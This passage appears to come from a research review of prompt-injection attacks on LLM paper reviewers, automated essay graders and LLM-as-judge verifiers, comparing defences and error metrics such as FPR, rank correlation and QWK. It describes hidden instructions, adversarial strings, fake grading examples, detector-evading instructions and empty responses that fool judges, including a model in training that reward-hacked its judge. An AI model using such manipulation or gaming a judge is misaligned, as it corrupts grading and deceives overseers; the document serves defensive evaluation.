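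Xin and colleagues give no margins of error for these comparisons. The standard error of each rho is about 0.03, and the three tests are not independent because they use the same papers. SafeReview's rho is higher on papers manipulated by Qwen3 4B (0.409) than on clean papers (0.391). Manipulated text is unlikely to help a model rank papers, so differences of about 0.02 can probably arise by chance.

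On clean papers, SafeReview's FPR was 29.5%, about the same as DeepReviewer's 30.1%, and its FNR was 36.7%, compared with DeepReviewer's 45.9%. This is good evidence that SafeReview does not resist manipulation by rejecting honest work. The lower FNR is surprising, because the training aims only to make reviews consistent. According to an appendix, however, the training pairs also took account of the conference's decisions, so the model may have learned something about quality from them.

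Attacks still raise SafeReview's FPR from 29.5% to between 37% and 45%, although its rho does not fall. When each model's FPR under attack is compared with its own clean FPR, repeated training prevents only 40% to 52% of the rise seen in DeepReviewer.

Xin and colleagues also cite a rise in rho among accepted papers under attack, from 0.013 to 0.154, as evidence that the training did not make the model unfair to good papers that are confidently written. But rho would be the same if every accepted paper lost a point, and the average score of these papers did fall, from 5.83 to 5.58. The average for rejected papers fell from 5.43 to 5.10. The lower FNR on clean papers is much better evidence of fairness.

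Longer training also made the reviewer accept fewer manipulated papers. After 30 steps, the number used in each round, it accepted 47.5% of them, with a rho of 0.409. After 40 steps it accepted 31%, with a rho of 0.390. Accuracy rose to 63% over the course of training. If that figure applies to step 40, the FPR there would be about 24% and the FNR about 58%, compared with 38% and 34% at step 30. A developer who looked only at the FPR would choose step 40, even though an FNR of 58% means rejecting most deserving papers. Rho would be little help in spotting this problem, since a drop of 0.019 could be chance.

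Xin and colleagues chose 30 steps because rho peaked there. The peak value matches the 0.409 in their main results, so they seem to have chosen the stopping point using the test papers. That tends to exaggerate a method's performance, because the highest of several noisy results is partly luck.

### Removing or rewriting suspicious text

A defense can also remove suspicious text and score the rest of the paper. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Give a Positive Review Only*, compared this with asking one model to look for hidden instructions and score the paper in the same response. They used 100 ICLR 2025 papers, with the model DeepSeek-Chat as the reviewer. Clean papers averaged 7.06, and a hidden instruction raised the average to 10.00. The last two columns count papers whose score under the defense differed from their clean score by more than 1.5 points:

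| Defense | Attacks detected | Average score | Papers too high | Papers too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model detects and scores | 99% | 7.27 | 25 | 17 |
| Separate detector, text removed | 88% | 7.38 | 12 | 0 |
| Same, with the detector told to act as a reviewer | 97% | 7.14 | 3 | 0 |

When one model did both jobs, the average score returned almost to its clean level, but 42 papers were still far from their clean scores. Errors in opposite directions cancel in an average but still disturb a ranking. Zhou and colleagues count as a success one paper that scored 8.0 when clean and 6 under the defense, which would be a serious loss for its authors. Removing the text before scoring avoided nearly all of these errors, probably because the scoring model never received the manipulative text and so could not penalize the paper for it.

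The combined defence was much weaker against an attacker who knew about it. When Zhou and colleagues had a model write instructions designed to escape detection, it caught only 24 of 100, and 30 papers scored more than 1.5 points too high. They did not test these instructions on the separate detector. They also did not run either defence on clean papers, so the false-positive rates of both are unknown.

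Teo and colleagues suggest a related design in which the model that makes the final assessment reads only the reviews, not the paper. The AI Scientist's reviewer works this way, and they think this may explain why the scores inferred from its written reviews rose so little under attack. The scores the reviewer itself gave still rose by 1.32 points, so the manipulation evidently reached the final assessment through the reviews.

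A detector can avoid many false alarms by checking whether a suspicious passage is visible. A detector that checks only the text cannot distinguish a hidden command from a security paper that openly quotes one. PhantomLint, the tool by Murray that flagged three of 3,257 accepted papers, first looks for passages that resemble known instructions. It then runs text-recognition software on an image of that part of the page and reports any suspicious words that are in the file but not in the image. It found the hidden text in all 26 test documents that Murray made, however the text was concealed. By design, it does not report manipulation that a human reader can see.

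Manipulation by rewording is visible in the text, so it needs a different defence. Kaneko tried paraphrasing papers before review, on the theory that the inflated score depends on exact wording. Paraphrasing the manipulated abstract removed part of the gain. Because a conference wouldn't know which passage an author had tuned, Kaneko also paraphrased up to ten randomly chosen paragraphs outside the abstract. This helped less, though paraphrasing more paragraphs gave more protection.

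Kaneko reports only the change in scores, not rho, the FPR or the effect on honest papers. Ordinary paraphrases of unmanipulated abstracts also raised scores slightly, so paraphrasing every submission might inflate honest papers' scores and thereby raise the FPR under a fixed cutoff. Paraphrasing could also introduce mistakes into a paper.

### Who pays for each error

When a conference accepts a fixed number of papers, a manipulated paper that the detector misses can take an honest author's place. With a fixed score cutoff, the missed paper harms readers and the conference's reputation instead.

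A false alarm always hurts an honest author, and the harm can go beyond losing a place in the ranking. *No Hidden Prompts Needed!* notes that most conferences reject a paper without review when they find a hidden instruction, and that the author may also face an accusation of misconduct. Researchers who study attacks on language models are probably affected most, because their papers quote such instructions.

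Honest papers greatly outnumber manipulated ones, so even a low false-alarm rate can do more damage than the cheating. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) cites earlier work that makes a very low rate a primary requirement for the same reason. Take a conference with 10,000 papers, of which 3,000 deserve acceptance, and a reviewer that ranks clean papers perfectly. The authors of 100 undeserving papers cheat and reach the top of the list. A detector then flags 10.6% of honest papers and 11.9% of manipulated ones, the rates that PromptGuard 2 appears to have had:

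| | FPR, fixed cutoff | FPR, quota of 3,000 | Deserving papers rejected, fixed cutoff | Deserving papers rejected, quota |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | 1.4% | 1.4% | 0 | 100 |
| With the detector | 1.3% | 4.5% | 318 | 318 |

With the cutoff, the detector slightly lowers the FPR but rejects 318 good papers. With the quota, it triples the FPR, because undeserving papers fill the places that honest authors lose. Even a detector that caught every cheater would have to flag fewer than about 3.3% of honest papers to reject fewer deserving papers than the cheating displaces. At PhantomLint's rate of 0.092%, such a detector would reject about three deserving papers.

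Organizers can reduce these harms by having a person read each flagged passage before anyone acts on it, which is practical for a few dozen papers but not for thousands. They would also have to exclude any text that the conference itself hid in papers to catch careless reviewers, since a good detector would flag every paper containing it. Removing the flagged text and scoring the rest does almost no harm to honest authors, but cheaters would lose nothing by trying unless there were a separate penalty.

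## Manipulated answers in automated grading

Schools and universities also use LLM reviewers to mark answers and essays, and students, like authors, have a reason to write for the model. A conference with limited places compares papers with one another, but a grade often certifies that a student has met a fixed standard, so any number of students may pass, including none. If manipulation raises every mark by the same amount, students who have not met the standard can pass, and rank correlation (rho) will not change.

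### Which measure suits which exam

In pass-or-fail marking, the error that matters most is passing work that should fail, and the false-positive rate (FPR) measures it directly. Researchers should also report the false-negative rate (FNR), as with conference reviewers.

Essays usually receive one of several grades, so the size of an error matters too. Giving a B essay an A is a smaller mistake than giving it an F. Yannakoudakis and Cummins (2015), in *Evaluating the performance of Automated Text Scoring systems*, argue that researchers should judge essay graders by agreement with human scores instead of correlation. A correlation stays the same if a grader scores every essay too high by the same amount, and it doesn't measure whether the grader puts the boundaries between grades in the right place. They still recommend reporting a rank correlation as a diagnostic. If agreement is low and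 rank correlation is high, the grader orders essays well but gives them the wrong scores.

A school that awards ten scholarships or a university that fills a fixed number of places is like a conference with a quota, so rho is useful there if the researcher also checks which students cross the cutoff. Many exams are used both to certify knowledge and to select students. A school-leaving exam, for example, can also determine which university a student enters. Evaluating the grader of such an exam requires both kinds of measure.

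### Quadratic weighted kappa

The usual measure of agreement for essay grading is quadratic weighted kappa (QWK). Albatarni and Elsayed, in *Quadratic Weighted Kappa Is Not Enough for Evaluating Automated Essay Scoring Models*, note that it has been the standard for over two decades despite repeated criticism. It can be written as:

QWK = 1 − (observed disagreement / chance disagreement)

Observed disagreement is the average squared difference between the model's grade and the human grade for the same essay. Chance disagreement is the average squared difference when each of the model's grades is paired with every human grade, which is the disagreement expected if the model's grades were shuffled at random among the essays. A QWK of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Because the differences are squared, an error of two grades counts four times as much as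 an error of one.

Suppose human graders give essays A to E the grades 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 on a scale of 1 to 7, and the pass mark is 4. Only A and B deserve to pass. The model agrees perfectly with the humans until students manipulate their essays:

| Model's grades for A to E | Average rise | Rho | QWK | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 (clean) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0/3 |
| 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 (every grade rises by 1) | 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 1/3 |
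| 7, 6, 5, 4, 3 (every grade rises by 2) | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 2/3 |
| 5, 4, 3, 2, 6 (only E rises) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 7, 7, 7, 7, 7 (everyone gets full marks) | 4 | undefined | 0 | 3/3 |

When every grade rises by 1, the observed disagreement is 1 and the chance disagreement is 5, so QWK is 1 − 1/5 = 0.80. Unlike rho, QWK falls when grades are inflated, but only slightly. Doewes, Kurdhi and Saxena, in *Evaluating Quadratic Weighted Kappa as the Standard Performance Metric*, describe a common rule that an automated grader needs a QWK of at least 0.70 to work alongside human graders. The inflated grader meets that standard although it gives every essay the wrong grade and passes a third of the failing ones. If a grader agrees perfectly with humans on clean essays, a uniform rise must exceed about 0.93 standard deviations of the human grades before QWK drops below 0.70.

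When only E's author cheats, the average rise and the FPR are the same as when every grade rises by 1, but QWK falls much further, to zero, because one very large error outweighs four correct grades. A drop in QWK can therefore come from general leniency, a scrambled order, or both, and rho helps to tell them apart.

QWK also depends on how much the essays differ in quality. Doewes and colleagues give an example in which one rater grades three essays 1, 2 and 3 and another grades them 2, 1 and 3, for a QWK of 0.50. If both raters had given the third essay a 4, QWK would have been 0.79 with the same disagreements. A test on essays of widely varying quality can therefore make inflation look less serious.

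QWK also depends on the choice of scale. For one essay question, Doewes and colleagues trained a grader on the average of two human scores and obtained a QWK of 0.66. When they used the sum of the same two scores, QWK rose to 0.74, enough to pass the 0.70 rule.

Yannakoudakis and Cummins found a related problem when most essays receive the same result. In their example, a grader that agrees with humans on 80% of pass-or-fail decisions has a kappa of 0.60 if half of the essays deserve to pass, but 0.49 if 80% do. They prefer Gwet's AC, an agreement coefficient that estimates chance agreement more conservatively.

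### Changing grades without changing accuracy

The main experiments on manipulated answers report success rates, average gains and sometimes accuracy, but none reports QWK or rank correlation under attack. The reported measures give some information about how the answers are ranked.

In *GradingAttack*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for attacks that change a grade while leaving the grader's overall accuracy almost the same, so that a routine accuracy check would miss them. They used four sets of mathematics problems, with answers written by 42 language models, and one set of science questions, with answers from real students. Seven small open models marked each answer right or wrong by comparing it with a solution.

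One attack added a string of characters computed from the grader's internal workings, and the other added an instruction in ordinary language. The success rate is the share of the grader's responses that contained the grade the attacker wanted. Across the five datasets, the average success rate was 15% to 28% for the computed string and 38% to 49% for the instruction.

Li, Zhou and colleagues combine success and stealth in a camouflage score. If s is the success rate and r is accuracy after the attack divided by accuracy before it, capped at 0.99, the settings they chose give:

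camouflage score = √s / (π√(r(1 − r)))

An attack that succeeds half the time scores 2.26 if the grader's accuracy doesn't change, but 0.75 if accuracy falls by 10%. The formula is flawed because it gives the same result for r and 1 − r, so an attack that cuts the grader's accuracy by 90% scores the same as one that cuts it by 10%.

The formula also lets readers work back from the published scores to the change in accuracy. For Mistral 7B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, the instruction succeeded 55% of the time and r was at the cap, so accuracy fell by no more than 1% of its original value and may have risen. Either offsetting errors or an attack that changed few grades could explain this, because the success rate also counts answers that the grader would have marked right anyway.

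Another of their measures, which is closer to a change in the FPR, shows that the success rate considerably overstates the damage. It tracks the share of answers originally marked wrong that the grader marks correct after the attack. On a set of Chinese college entrance problems, this share rose by more than 35 percentage points, with a success rate of about 50%. On another set, the computed string raised it by just over 15 points, with a success rate above 35%.

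The most successful attack was not well camouflaged. With the instruction added, Qwen2.5 14B gave the desired grade 98% to 99.9% of the time and lost at least 29% to 48% of its original accuracy, depending on the dataset. A grader that marks almost every answer as correct can barely rank them. If half of the answers were correct, the rho between its marks and the true marks could be at most about 0.14.

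Li, Zhou and colleagues also tried changing grades in both directions, and found that this improved success and camouflage. It hides a rise in the pass rate better, but a student has little reason to lower their own grade. Turning a correct decision into a wrong one reduces accuracy whether the grade goes up or down.

The 49% success rate on the entrance problems also depends on more access than most students have, because the attacker could add text outside the student's answer. When the added text stayed next to the answer, where a student could plausibly put it, success fell to between 15% and 30%.

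### Hidden instructions under a rubric

In *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM-Based Automatic Grading Systems* (Li, Filippov and colleagues, 2026), the attacker is an ordinary student who can't see the grading instructions and must use the same text for every question. The study criticizes *GradingAttack* for measuring success only by the loss of accuracy, which is not quite fair because *GradingAttack* also counts how often the attack produces the desired grade. But loss of accuracy alone is a poor measure of success for a student who wants a higher mark.

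Li, Filippov and colleagues collected 100 real answers to each of 30 questions on artificial intelligence, essay writing, chemistry and earth science. Five models graded them with a rubric, which lists what an answer must contain to earn each mark. The attacks were handwritten instructions, instructions that another model had refined by trial and error, and a long series of fake grading examples in which poor answers received full marks.

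On average, 56.9% of attacks raised the score. The graders differed widely:

- Llama 3.1 8B raised every score when it read the handwritten instructions, by an average of 40% to 83% of the scale, depending on the subject.
- Gemini 3 Flash raised 84% to 91% of scores under the same attack, by an average of 20% to 76% of the scale.
- Claude Sonnet 4.6 raised fewer than 10% of scores under either kind of instruction, and sometimes lowered the average. The fake examples still raised between 20% and 72% of its scores.

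This success rate counts any rise, however small. Li, Filippov and colleagues graded each answer five times and averaged the results, but a slight random difference could still count as a success. The large average gains can't be chance, however.

The study had human grades for the answers but does not report how many failing answers passed. In the worst case, if scores rose by an average of 83% of the scale, the clean average was at most 17% and the manipulated average at least 83%. With a pass mark of half the scale, at most about 35% of the clean answers and at least 65% of the manipulated ones would have passed. The false-positive rate almost certainly rose sharply, unless the grader had been failing a great many good answers before the manipulation.

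The effect on ranking is harder to infer. When scores cluster near the top of a four-point or five-point scale, many must be tied. But a smaller average gain could come from all scores rising equally or from a few students overtaking the rest.

A warning in the grading instructions reduced the success of handwritten instructions and fake examples, but most graders other than Claude still raised more than 30% of scores. The warning changed the scores of honest answers by less than 1% of the scale on average.

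PIGuard, a separate detector, worked better, catching 94% of the handwritten attacks and 78% of the fake examples. Even if teachers had restored the original score of every answer it caught, the fake examples would still have raised 15% to 23% of scores.

PIGuard's results imply that it flagged roughly 0.4% of honest answers. That rate is low, but if ten students in a thousand cheated with handwritten instructions, PIGuard would catch about nine and wrongly flag about four honest students.

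### Resistance in larger models

*This is an Excellent Paper* (Wanjura, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Wharton School, is more reassuring. It used 72 student papers and 72 longer professional papers. The graders were Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, two settings of GPT-5.2, and the older and smaller GPT-4o mini. They gave each paper up to 2 points on each of five criteria, for a maximum of 10. Every model graded every paper ten times without a hidden instruction and ten times under each of six conditions, in which a short or long instruction was hidden in one of three positions in the paper.

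Hidden instructions raised the larger models' scores by an average of 2.6 percentage points, or about a quarter of a point out of 10. Scores from Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 barely changed. Gemini 3 Pro gave the longer papers more than one extra point under some conditions, and GPT-4o mini's scores rose by nearly two points on average.

The gap between this result and the 56.9% success rate probably has several causes. Apart from Claude Sonnet, the models Li, Filippov and colleagues tested were smaller or cheaper, and their fake examples were a stronger attack than anything in the Wharton test. The answers in their test were also much shorter, so the added text made up more of what the grader read. In both studies, Claude models mostly resisted plain instructions.

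Wanjura and colleagues consider the average effect on the larger models negligible for most grading, but it might matter for a student just below a pass mark. The average also doesn't show how the gains were distributed. If every paper gained the average of 0.26 points, the order would stay the same and few papers would cross a cutoff. If one paper in 20 gained five points and the others gained nothing, the average would be almost the same, but those papers could overtake most of the class. If no paper lost points, at most about a quarter of them could have gained at least one point. Wanjura and colleagues report only average scores, so neither rho nor the FPR can be calculated.

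The larger grading models mentioned an attempted manipulation in only 1.4% of the runs, and GPT-4o mini never did. A teacher therefore can't treat the lack of a warning as evidence that a paper contains no manipulation.

### A pass or a top grade

Milani, Franzoni and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Is Fooled*, tested hidden instructions that a cheating student might use to get either just a pass or a top grade. They used 32 real answers to a business exam at Hong Kong Baptist University, marked out of 12, and six chatbots that newer models have since replaced.

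When a chatbot graded one answer at a time, both kinds of instruction always worked. The requests for a pass raised grades by an average of just 1.4 to 2.3 points, enough to pass every failing answer tested, so the FPR measured against each chatbot's own clean grades rose from zero to 100%. In one case, Copilot raised a failing answer from 3 to the pass mark of 4, a change so small that it would hardly affect rho.

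The requests for a top grade raised scores by 3.8 to 5.6 points. Milani and colleagues call a top grade the "top 25%", but they define it as at least 9 of the 12 marks, so any number of students could reach it. A student who rises from 3 to 9 marks would also overtake much of the class.

When the chatbots graded the whole class in one session, attacks aimed at a top grade succeeded only 9% to 63% of the time. However, four of the six chatbots became so lenient that they failed none of the unmanipulated answers, including any that deserved to fail, so the researchers couldn't test with those four whether an attack would turn a fail into a pass.

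### Judges that accept empty answers

Some LLM reviewers receive a question, a reference answer and a response, and return only a yes or no on whether the response is correct. Developers also use these judges to train other models, rewarding each response that the judge accepts. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a model in training that stopped solving problems and wrote only short opening phrases, which the judge accepted as correct.

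They then gave 12 judges ten empty responses, such as a punctuation mark or a generic opening phrase, on five sets of questions. None of these responses contains an answer, so every acceptance is a false positive, and the FPR is simply the share accepted. Rank correlation is undefined because all the responses are equally wrong. Here are the results for seven of the judges, along with their accuracy on a standard test with ordinary answers:

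| Judge | Accuracy on ordinary answers | Average FPR on empty answers | Highest FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 92.5% | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 94.3% | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 94.2% | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 89.1% | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 95.0% | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| OpenAI o1 | 95.7% | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Master-RM 7B | 94.5% | 0.1% | 2.9% |

Qwen2.5 72B and GPT-4o were almost equally accurate on ordinary answers and agreed with humans about equally well, but Qwen accepted more than four times as many empty answers. A general accuracy test would hardly reveal this difference. If 1% of the answers in an exam were empty, Qwen would pass two thirds of the empty ones, but its accuracy would fall only from 94.3% to about 93.7%.

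A low average FPR can also hide a high FPR on particular questions. Claude 4 Sonnet accepted 0.7% of empty answers to questions from many subjects, but 28% of empty answers to problems from a difficult mathematics competition.

High accuracy limits the FPR on ordinary wrong answers. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026), a study of how judges can be exploited, tested six judges on 1,000 answers, half of them right, and reported balanced accuracies of 93% to 99%. Even the weakest judge could therefore have accepted at most about 13% of the ordinary wrong answers. That limit doesn't apply to answers unlike those in the test.

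The judge may make these mistakes partly because it supplies the missing answer itself. In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026) read some of the cases in which Qwen2.5 72B had accepted an empty response, and found that it had ignored the lack of content and reconstructed a correct justification from the reference answer. This fits another result from Zhao and colleagues. When they removed the question from the judge's instructions, Qwen2.5 72B's FPR on grade-school mathematics fell from 88% to zero, perhaps because the model could no longer solve the problem itself. The FPR fell only from 62% to 50% on open-ended reasoning questions, where a judge often needs the question to assess the answer.

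Asking the judge to reason step by step and taking a majority vote of five runs did not reliably reduce false positives. It lowered Qwen2.5 72B's average false-positive rate from 67% to 51% but raised the 7B version's from 13% to 40%.

Training worked much better. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 model-written solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, and labeled them wrong. They trained Master-RM on these and 160,000 ordinary examples. It accepted almost no empty answers and agreed with humans as well as GPT-4o did. The training examples did not include the ten test responses, so the model had not simply memorized which phrases to reject.

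Deng and colleagues found Qwen2.5 72B much more resistant than Zhao and colleagues had. It rejected more than 90% of empty answers and attempted manipulations when it graded science questions with a detailed rubric. The rubric had five labels, including ones for irrelevant and off-topic answers, which may have made empty answers easier to reject than they would be with a yes-or-no choice. But accuracy on ordinary answers fell from 76% with two labels to 57% with five.

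Deng and colleagues reported Spearman's rho only for accidental changes such as typing errors and synonyms, not for attacks. They warned that the measure isn't valid for the five labels, because "contradictory" and "irrelevant" are different kinds of failure with no natural order. For such a rubric, a table showing how often each label replaces another would be more useful than any single correlation.

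Later work suggests that the results for empty answers depend on how hard the attacker searches. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on these judges, text found by searching a judge's likely outputs raised the FPR above 90% in 22 of 24 judge-dataset combinations. More realistic additions produced an FPR of 27.5% to 58% on judges built from Llama models, and at most 23% on those built from Qwen or Gemma.

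*Checking the Checkers* also cites a strict mathematics judge that accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones. Similarly, in tests by Zhao and colleagues, the smallest Qwen2.5 model had the lowest false-positive rate of its family on empty answers, but its agreement with humans on ordinary answers was barely better than chance.
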